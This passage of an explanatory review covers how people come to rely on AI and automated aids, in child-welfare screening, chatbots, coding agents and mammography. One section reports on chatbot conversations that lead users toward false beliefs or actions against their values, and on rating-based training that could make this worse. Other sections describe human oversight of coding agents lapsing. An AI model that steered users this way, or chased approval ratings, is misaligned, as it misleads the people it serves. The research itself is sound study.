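Workers used these beliefs to decide when to give a score less weight. If separated parents had repeatedly reported each other during a custody dispute, a worker might attribute a high score to the number of reports and discount the score. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, was wary of entering too many allegations if they would raise it unfairly. The county had kept the model's workings from its staff in the hope of preventing this kind of adjustment.

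All four supervisors and four of the screeners said they used the score when they were unsure about a case or, for one of them, in a hurry. Using it in doubtful cases is close to what its designers intended, but workers mostly wanted to know whether a child was in danger now, while the score predicts removal over two years. One supervisor described having doubts about a case, seeing a high score and then feeling certain that it needed an investigation. Agreement between a worker and the score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the worker has often read many of the same records that the tool uses. Screeners also get less new information from the score as they become better at guessing it.

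Some workers also used the score to check themselves for prejudice. One screener found it helpful in cases such as reports of a dirty house, where it was hard to separate risk to the child from moral judgement of the family.

Others agreed with the score to protect themselves. Workers knew that an analytics team monitored how often they overrode high scores, and some said they had followed a score against their own judgement so that nobody could accuse them of not using the tool. Counting agreements would therefore overstate how much workers trusted the score. Interview answers can also be inaccurate. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers then watched the screener switch to recommending an investigation because the score was high.

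### How workers handled wrong scores

A fault in the tool let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova study what workers did when the score was wrong (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes calculated a score from incomplete information, though most scores were still right or nearly right. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one workers had seen.

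Workers sent an investigator 66% of the cases that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Scores that were too high made a clear difference only at the top of the scale.

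The workers could correct for a wrong score without realising it was wrong. They could see the family's full records and had details from the phone call, so a worried screener could recommend an investigation whatever the score. But they sent more than half of the wrongly flagged cases for investigation, compared with about 45% of all cases. The error may have led to investigations that some of these families would otherwise have avoided.

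The study has two weaknesses. It measures correctness by the tool's recalculated score, not by whether the child was in danger. The recalculation also used records that could have changed after the decision, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If investigations led to changes that raised the score, the workers would seem better at spotting underestimates than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had little effect on the scores.

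They also point out that these workers had learned to do the job without a score. By the time of Kawakami's visits, at least four of the nine screeners had never worked without one. Workers also thought they had become less likely to disagree with the tool, partly because they had given up on getting the county to act on their feedback. They may therefore have become less able to correct the tool's errors than workers were in its first 17 months.

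Workers who depart from a score can also correct for problems other than technical faults. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that child welfare workers' decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool's recommendations. One worker said that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with a family's situation today.

### What a chatbot transcript can show

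With chatbots, researchers can study far more people, but only through what those people type. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that are not their own, or act against their own values.

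A small language model first screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential harm. If it rated a conversation moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

| What the conversation could lead to | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
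|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements that are not the user's own | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions against the user's values | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

These figures depend on how well the model classified conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Even a low error rate matters when an event is rare. If the model wrongly found signs of a harmful action in one conversation in 10,000, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.018%.

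Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of harm are probably higher than those they found, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to mention it. If someone asks Claude to draft a reply to a partner's message, the transcript would look the same whether she sent the draft, rewrote it, showed it to a friend or deleted it. Some users, though, asked what to say, accepted the text with little or no change and came straight back for the next message, which suggests that they were sending Claude's words.

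To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone who began by asking for help with one difficult message later asked for help with every such message. They found that moderate or severe potential became more common over a year in conversations that users had rated. People's habits may have changed, or different people may have been giving ratings.

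Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that judged its chatbot by these ratings could miss the problem, or make it worse by training the chatbot to get better ratings.

### Using a chatbot to check a doctor's advice

Some people use a chatbot to check what a professional has told them. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) studied 337 discussions that mentioned AI on China's largest online forum for lymphoma patients and their carers. In 23% of them, someone had used AI to check, challenge or support a clinician's advice or a decision about care. This does not show how common the practice is among patients, because people satisfied with a chatbot's answer have less reason to post about it.

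In one discussion, a doctor had advised a patient against a treatment for a second condition, but an AI strongly recommended it and supplied references. Experienced members explained that the treatment came in two forms and that only one was risky for people with weakened immune systems. The patient went to other doctors, who acted in line with the AI's advice. The AI's disagreement with the first doctor was useful because it led the patient to investigate further, as with the paralegal who rereads a clause when a chatbot contradicts her.

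People rarely found out from the forum how reliable the AI was. Members started 76 discussions to compare conflicting sources of advice, and 69 of these included an AI's output. In 71% of the 76, nobody who replied commented on the AI. The replies usually addressed the medical problem or the person's fear instead, which may well have been more helpful at the time.

When members did assess the AI, they could misjudge it. One frightened patient posted an AI's alarming interpretation of a blood test, and somebody suggested that the AI had misread the report, but the uploaded image showed a result abnormal enough to cause concern. Members did quickly correct a claim that an expensive drug had become reimbursable, which they could check against public information.

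People in laboratory experiments did not learn which chatbots to trust when they had no feedback, and many forum users are in a similar position. One forum member warned others never to confront their doctor with an AI's answer. A patient who follows this advice may avoid an argument, but the doctor then has less chance to correct the chatbot's errors.

The study's categories are somewhat uncertain, because a language model extracted the details of each discussion and only one person checked them.

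### Doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it

A person can doubt a chatbot's answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate these steps in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research relevant to chatbots that provide information on an organisation's behalf. Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether she can claim a refund after her flight. Skepticism means recognising that the answer may be wrong. Attempted verification means looking for the airline's refund policy, and successful verification means finding that it contradicts the answer. In the broad sense of reliance used here, she relies on the answer if it leads her to buy the ticket.

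Nearly all of the 18 studies the review classifies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. This makes it hard to explain why people followed a wrong answer. A study that recorded only the final decision would not show whether they never doubted the answer, and so need a reason to check it, or doubted it but could not find the policy, and so need a better source.

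More detailed records can separate them. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that the review cites, 77 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip, and the researchers inserted plausible false information into its answers. People who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. The researchers could have missed this overreliance if they had only asked people whether they had doubts.

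Since a chatbot has no single intended task, the best way to identify an unintended use is to ask which feature of an answer people rely on, and whether anyone designed it to convey what they infer from it. For example, developers want answers to read well, but a reader may take fluent writing as a sign that the content is accurate. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent and confident. In that case, fluency should not change a reader's opinion of whether an answer is accurate.

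Explanations had a similar effect in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which the review also describes. They made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Including sources made people rely less on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help because they make answers easier to check.

Someone may take a citation as proof without opening it. An invented citation can look just like a real one, so the presence of a citation is weak evidence that the answer is true. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for submitting documents with citations made up by an AI. Citations are meant to help users check an answer, but these lawyers took them as a reason not to. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations. Like other incident records, it cannot show how often lawyers skip the check.

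### New and experienced users of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with about 750 used it in more than 40%. The paper also measured interruptions per turn, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone interrupts it. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

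Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but interruptions could become more common even if people paid no more attention, because users who turn on automatic approval can no longer refuse a bad action when asked and have to interrupt instead. Interruptions are also not always corrections, since about 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The logs also do not record what share of the agent's mistakes either group caught.

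The rate of automatic approval could have risen without individual users changing their habits. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 newcomers always use automatic approval and the other 800 never do. If 100 of the first group and 150 of the second reach 750 sessions, the rate of automatic approval doubles from 20% to 40%.

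To measure how individuals change, researchers would have to compare each person's early and late sessions. They could also compare the early sessions of people who stayed with those of people who left, to see whether the two groups had different habits from the start. Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions, so it could make both comparisons.

The same problem affects evidence that people get better at using chatbots. In its March report on the economic effects of AI, Anthropic (2026) finds that people who have used Claude longer have more successful conversations. The Decoder reports a difference of about four percentage points after adjusting for the task, the model, the type of use and the country. Practice could explain this, but so could people with poor results giving up on Claude. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), Anthropic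 discusses this possibility and the possibility that early adopters differ from people who joined later.

Knowledge of the task may matter more than time spent with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and used a model to rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. Sessions with apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. However, the rating depended partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so a user could seem less expert because the session went badly.

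### What programmers check

Permission prompts are meant to make a programmer review a command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them and treats this as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure alone does not prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

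The same article describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt that showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Testers who had seen more prompts may have differed in other ways, such as working faster, but the pattern is consistent with people learning from a long run of harmless requests to expect the next one to be harmless. The testers were not doing their own work, so they may have been less careful than usual.

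Users examine plans much more closely than commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A programmer who has read the plan may see less need to read each command, which saves effort on routine work. But a command can do damage that nobody could have predicted from the plan.

Many programmers also check the finished work. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real coding sessions, finds that the most common type of user is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and meticulously corrects the agent's output. Others look into the agent's work only when they have a particular question. Users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) did not continuously monitor the record of an agent's actions, and some cared mainly about the final result.

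*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions, in which developers relied on coding agents to write code and to do some of the work of understanding and validating it. An agent that misunderstood the request when writing the code may misunderstand it again when checking the code. A programmer who treats the agent's approval as a second opinion may then be relying on a check that tends to miss the agent's own errors.

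Logs are much less informative about why a programmer wanted a suggestion. She may have forgotten the exact syntax of a command and need only to recognise it, or she may have made her own plan and need an independent one to compare it with. If she types the same request in both cases, the log will be identical.

Regular users can also be wrong about which agent suits them. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 users of coding agents predicted how they would rank several agents, then compared replays of their own sessions without knowing which agent had produced each one. Fourteen ranked the agents differently from their prediction, and ten changed their first choice. Some of these changes could be chance, since similar agents can easily swap places. But most users found that the replays taught them something new about the agents, even though they had already used agents for their own work.

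## Trials of ways to keep learned uses safe

A designer who wants to prevent harm from a learned use has to guess what causes the harm, so a trial of a countermeasure also tests that guess. For example, hiding a computer's prompts until a reader asks for them should help readers who notice something but misjudge it, but not those who overlook it.

### Showing prompts only on request

Radiologists are supposed to use prompts to find things they have overlooked, but many also use them to judge things they have already found. Researchers in the Netherlands built a workstation for this second use. The radiologist clicks on an area that looks suspicious. If the software has marked it, the workstation outlines the area and shows a score for how likely it is to be cancer. If nothing appears, she can treat that as evidence against cancer. She cannot display all the marks at once, so false prompts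 on areas she considers normal never distract her.

Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, tested the workstation with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms. They read 120 cases, including 40 cancers that the original screening had missed, with and without the software. At thresholds that would wrongly recall fewer than 10% of healthy women, they located an average of 25.1% of the cancers without the software and 34.8% with it. Reading time barely changed. Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists, who improved from 25% to 39%. The radiologists improved from 25% to 29%, and one of the four did worse.

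In a larger study of this design, *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013), Hupse, Samulski and colleagues had nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases twice, once with prompts on request and once with ordinary prompts. The main outcome was roughly the average share of cancers that readers located while wrongly recalling no more than 20% of healthy women. It was 0.57 without help and 0.62 with prompts on request, while ordinary prompts brought no improvement. The reported p-value of 0.009 is for prompts on request compared with no help, not with ordinary prompts.

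Fierce Healthcare's *CAD on-demand improves reader interpretation* reports that readers found 73 of the 80 cancers with prompts on request and 67 with ordinary prompts. These counts are weaker evidence than the main outcome, because readers can also find more cancers by recalling more women, including healthy ones.

The design removes the protection against oversights that prompts were invented to provide. In the 2010 study, the software correctly marked cancer in 41 places. On average, readers neither clicked on nor reported five of these, and the radiologists missed six or seven when working without the software.

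Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, found no benefit from showing prompts on request. More than 40 non-experts searched artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium specks. They found 67.3% of the clusters without prompts and 65.7% with prompts on request, and the typical participant opened only 15 of the 36 correct prompts. Their lack of expertise may explain this. The type of target may also matter, because the Dutch studies used masses, which readers often see but misjudge, whereas people can easily overlook tiny specks and so never click on them to open the prompt.

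In a second experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues added a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the whole image was to contain a cluster. People spent over 10% longer on images that scored above 5, and at least 5% less time on those that scored below 4. They did not find significantly more clusters. Hiding individual prompts may therefore do little to stop people from searching less if they also take a low overall score to mean that an image has no cluster.

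### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are designs meant to make people think for themselves before they take advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

In one online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some versions showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing versions required people to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

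| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system as complex (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The three forcing designs led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions, but on questions where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without an AI. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so having people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion was not clearly better than making them wait for it.

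With forcing, people did 19 percentage points better on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong but only one point better overall, so they must have done about five points worse on the rest. On these rough figures, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with any AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

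People found the forcing versions more complex but did not trust or like them significantly less. These versions mainly benefited people who enjoy demanding thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, users often find the designs that reduce over-reliance most frustrating or cumbersome. If a hospital introduced such a design, staff might soon learn to click through it.

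Forcing designs do not always work on professional judgements either. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Rating mammograms before seeing an AI's ratings gave radiologists little protection from being misled in a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI's ratings of suspicion, 30% of which the researchers had secretly moved up or down by one category. When radiologists saw an altered rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own rating first, they changed it to match the altered one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

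Pesapane's team still recommends that radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI and write down their impression. A hospital could use this record to see which decisions the AI had changed, and use the disagreements for teaching. Without it, a radiologist who changes her mind after seeing the AI's rating may never learn that her first impression was right.

### Letting people see the system fail

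Seeing a system fail affects people more than being told that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss faults during training, two out of ten.

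In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. Those who had seen earlier misses had also checked the system more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the students who had only been warned.

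When the aid missed another fault later, the gap had almost disappeared (22% and 18%). The warned students had apparently learned from one miss during the session what the others had learned in training. In a real plant, however, that first miss could cause an accident.

The training did not help with a different kind of failure. At the end of the session, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not check the system more often when the aid was silent. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that matters, which is difficult if nobody has seen some of them yet.

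A single wrong diagnosis can have a lasting effect on how carefully people check an aid's later diagnoses. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 students a similar task. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a wrong one. Of the students who had seen the early error, 4.5% followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the early error looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to check each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others.

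Checking more does not always prevent the error. Of the eleven students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that could have shown it was wrong. Four of these five seem not to have taken in what they saw. A system that recorded only whether people opened the right screens would have counted them as careful.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, since some trained students still made errors. But the fall from 20.4% to 4.5% is large, and it took only one staged failure. None of the experiments included a follow-up weeks later to measure how long the effect lasted.

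### Explaining the advice

Explanations are meant to help people recognise bad advice, but a plausible one can make it more convincing. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people consider whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations in the paper's five studies, with 731 participants, reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the problem. A route drawn through a maze meets this condition because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, whereas a list of factors behind a risk score usually doesn't.

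In Pesapane's study, explanations worked unusually well. In a later session, the six radiologists also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. When they saw an altered rating before giving their own, they followed it in 17.8% of readings, down from 36.1%. For the two junior radiologists, the rate fell from 25 of 60 readings (41.7%) to 12 of 60 (20.0%). The heatmaps also halved the rate at which readers switched from their own first rating to an altered one, to 17.2%.

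The true effect of the heatmaps may be smaller. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential, with the heatmaps last, so readers may have improved partly because they had already seen the same mammograms twice. In the study's adjusted analysis, heatmaps reduced the odds of following an altered rating by 44%, which would lower the original 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%.

The researchers created the errors by changing the AI's rating after it had analysed the image, which may also have made heatmaps more useful than they would be in practice. If the researchers left the heatmap unchanged, it still reflected the original analysis and could have contradicted the altered rating. When an AI makes a real mistake, the same faulty analysis produces both the rating and the heatmap, so the heatmap may support the mistake.

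Explanations had much less effect in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which the AI model was systematically biased. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with the biased model's predictions and 63.9% when explanations accompanied them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Heatmaps are also of limited help to readers who take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, because an AI that has missed a cancer may not highlight the place where they need to look.

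### Updates that break what users have learned

People who have learned when to trust a system can misjudge it after its makers improve it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers could either accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed for them and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and workers could learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

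Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In one group, the update removed some of Marvin's old errors without adding new ones. For example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without the update. In another group, Marvin also began to fail on objects it used to get right. These workers did worse than people whose Marvin had never been updated, because they had to learn its errors again.

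Because of how the task pays, a better advisor can greatly reduce a worker's earnings. A worker who knows exactly when to trust the original Marvin accepts its answer on 80% of objects and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, all the updated Marvin's errors fall on objects she has learned to trust it with. Until she notices, she accepts right answers on 65% of objects and wrong ones on 15%, and earns an average of 0.2 cents per object.

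Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

In the worst case above, the compatibility score is 65/80, or 81%. Real updates can score much lower. The researchers retrained a model for predicting deaths in hospital, using 25 times as many examples. The new version was more accurate overall, but its compatibility score was 40%.

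Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors when they train the updated model:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right)

A larger λ makes the update more compatible. In tests on three real datasets, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adjusted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. Neither method helps someone whose work depends on a feature that the developers don't measure, such as when an alarm usually sounds.

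In its *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS breast screening programme*, the UK NSC prefers periodic updates, evaluated before release, to continuous ones that may drift. Researchers have begun to compare versions of screening software. One team ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening*. Another used an external quality-assurance scheme to compare two versions of a commercial product, but *Monitoring AI software updates in mammography* notes that this study did not assess how the AI influenced human readers.

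An audit for readers should list the cancers that the old version marked and the new one doesn't, because readers' habits are most likely to fail on those. It should also cover the surrounding equipment. In one set of screening records, a software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women an AI would have recalled.

### Seeding errors and weighing silence

Alberdi and colleagues proposed in 2005 that screening programmes occasionally give readers fictitious cases on which the software is wrong. This would extend failure training into ordinary work, where real misses are rare and readers seldom hear about them. Anthropic's experiment with fake dangerous commands used a similar method to measure how often programmers noticed the commands, not to teach the programmers.

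Seeding can make readers overestimate how often unmarked mammograms contain cancer, especially if they learn well from the seeded cases. Suppose the software leaves 4,000 of a reader's mammograms unmarked each year, and four of these contain cancer. If the programme adds 12 fictitious unmarked cancers, she will see cancer in about one unmarked case in 250 instead of one in 1,000. If she adjusts to that rate, she will be too suspicious of unmarked cases and may recall more healthy women. Telling her afterwards which cases were fictitious could help, as could choosing the kinds of cancer that the software tends to miss.

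Alberdi and colleagues' other proposal was a procedure for giving the right weight to the absence of a mark. Samulski and colleagues came close to testing it when they used a formula to combine readers' scores with the software's. For each area a reader had reported, they took a weighted average of the two scores, counting a missing mark as zero. The formula raised the share of cancers located from 25.1% to 32.9%. Radiologists' results were slightly better with the formula than when they used the marks themselves (32.7% against 29.3%), but non-radiologists' results were worse (33.0% against 39.2%).

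The researchers doubted that clinicians would accept such a formula. It also gives the software's silence the same weight in every case, although silence is less informative when the cancer is hard to see. A procedure for readers would have to specify the cases in which they should largely ignore silence, and someone would have to update the procedure as the software changed.

### Blocking unintended uses or designing for them

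Alberdi and colleagues describe two opposite responses to readers who take a missing prompt as reassurance. Designers can change the tool so that breaking the reading rules becomes impractical or harder to justify, for example by locking in any recall the reader chose before the prompts appeared. Alternatively, they can accept that a missing prompt carries information and help readers use it.

The case for blocking this habit is that people cannot tell when it is about to fail. They learn to trust the AI's silence on easy cases, where it is reliable, and then trust it on hard ones too. Of the cancers that a modern AI missed, readers found far fewer when using it than when reading alone, AuntMinnie reported. The patients harmed may not be the ones who benefit from fewer false recalls. A product tested as an aid to attention may also never have been tested as a way to rule out cancer, in which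 case nobody knows how safe the learned use is.

One reason to accept learned uses is that a ban is hard to enforce. Preventing a reader from cancelling recalls would not stop her from becoming stricter about what she recalls in the first place. If she is going to use the information anyway, designers can at least test that use and improve it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest making the software more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, perhaps adjusting it to each reader. Its silence would then be more reliable where readers most need it. The Dutch experiments also suggest that readers can make better decisions when a tool openly supports this use.

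Combining the two approaches would be difficult. A workstation could show marks on request while the reader works and then, before she closes the case, display any she had not opened. In the 2010 study, this would have shown the average reader the five correct marks she neither opened nor reported, along with about 274 false ones. Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening, so false marks would outnumber correct ones by far more, and readers would have good reason to ignore the final display.

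Accepting a learned use seems better when designers can measure how reliable the signal is in hard cases and another check can catch what it misses. Blocking the use makes more sense when one failure could be disastrous and people have another way to get what they need. Guerlain's separate alarms for plant operators partly accept the learned use and partly block it, but her patent does not report how often operators left the safety limits alone once they had the separate alarms.
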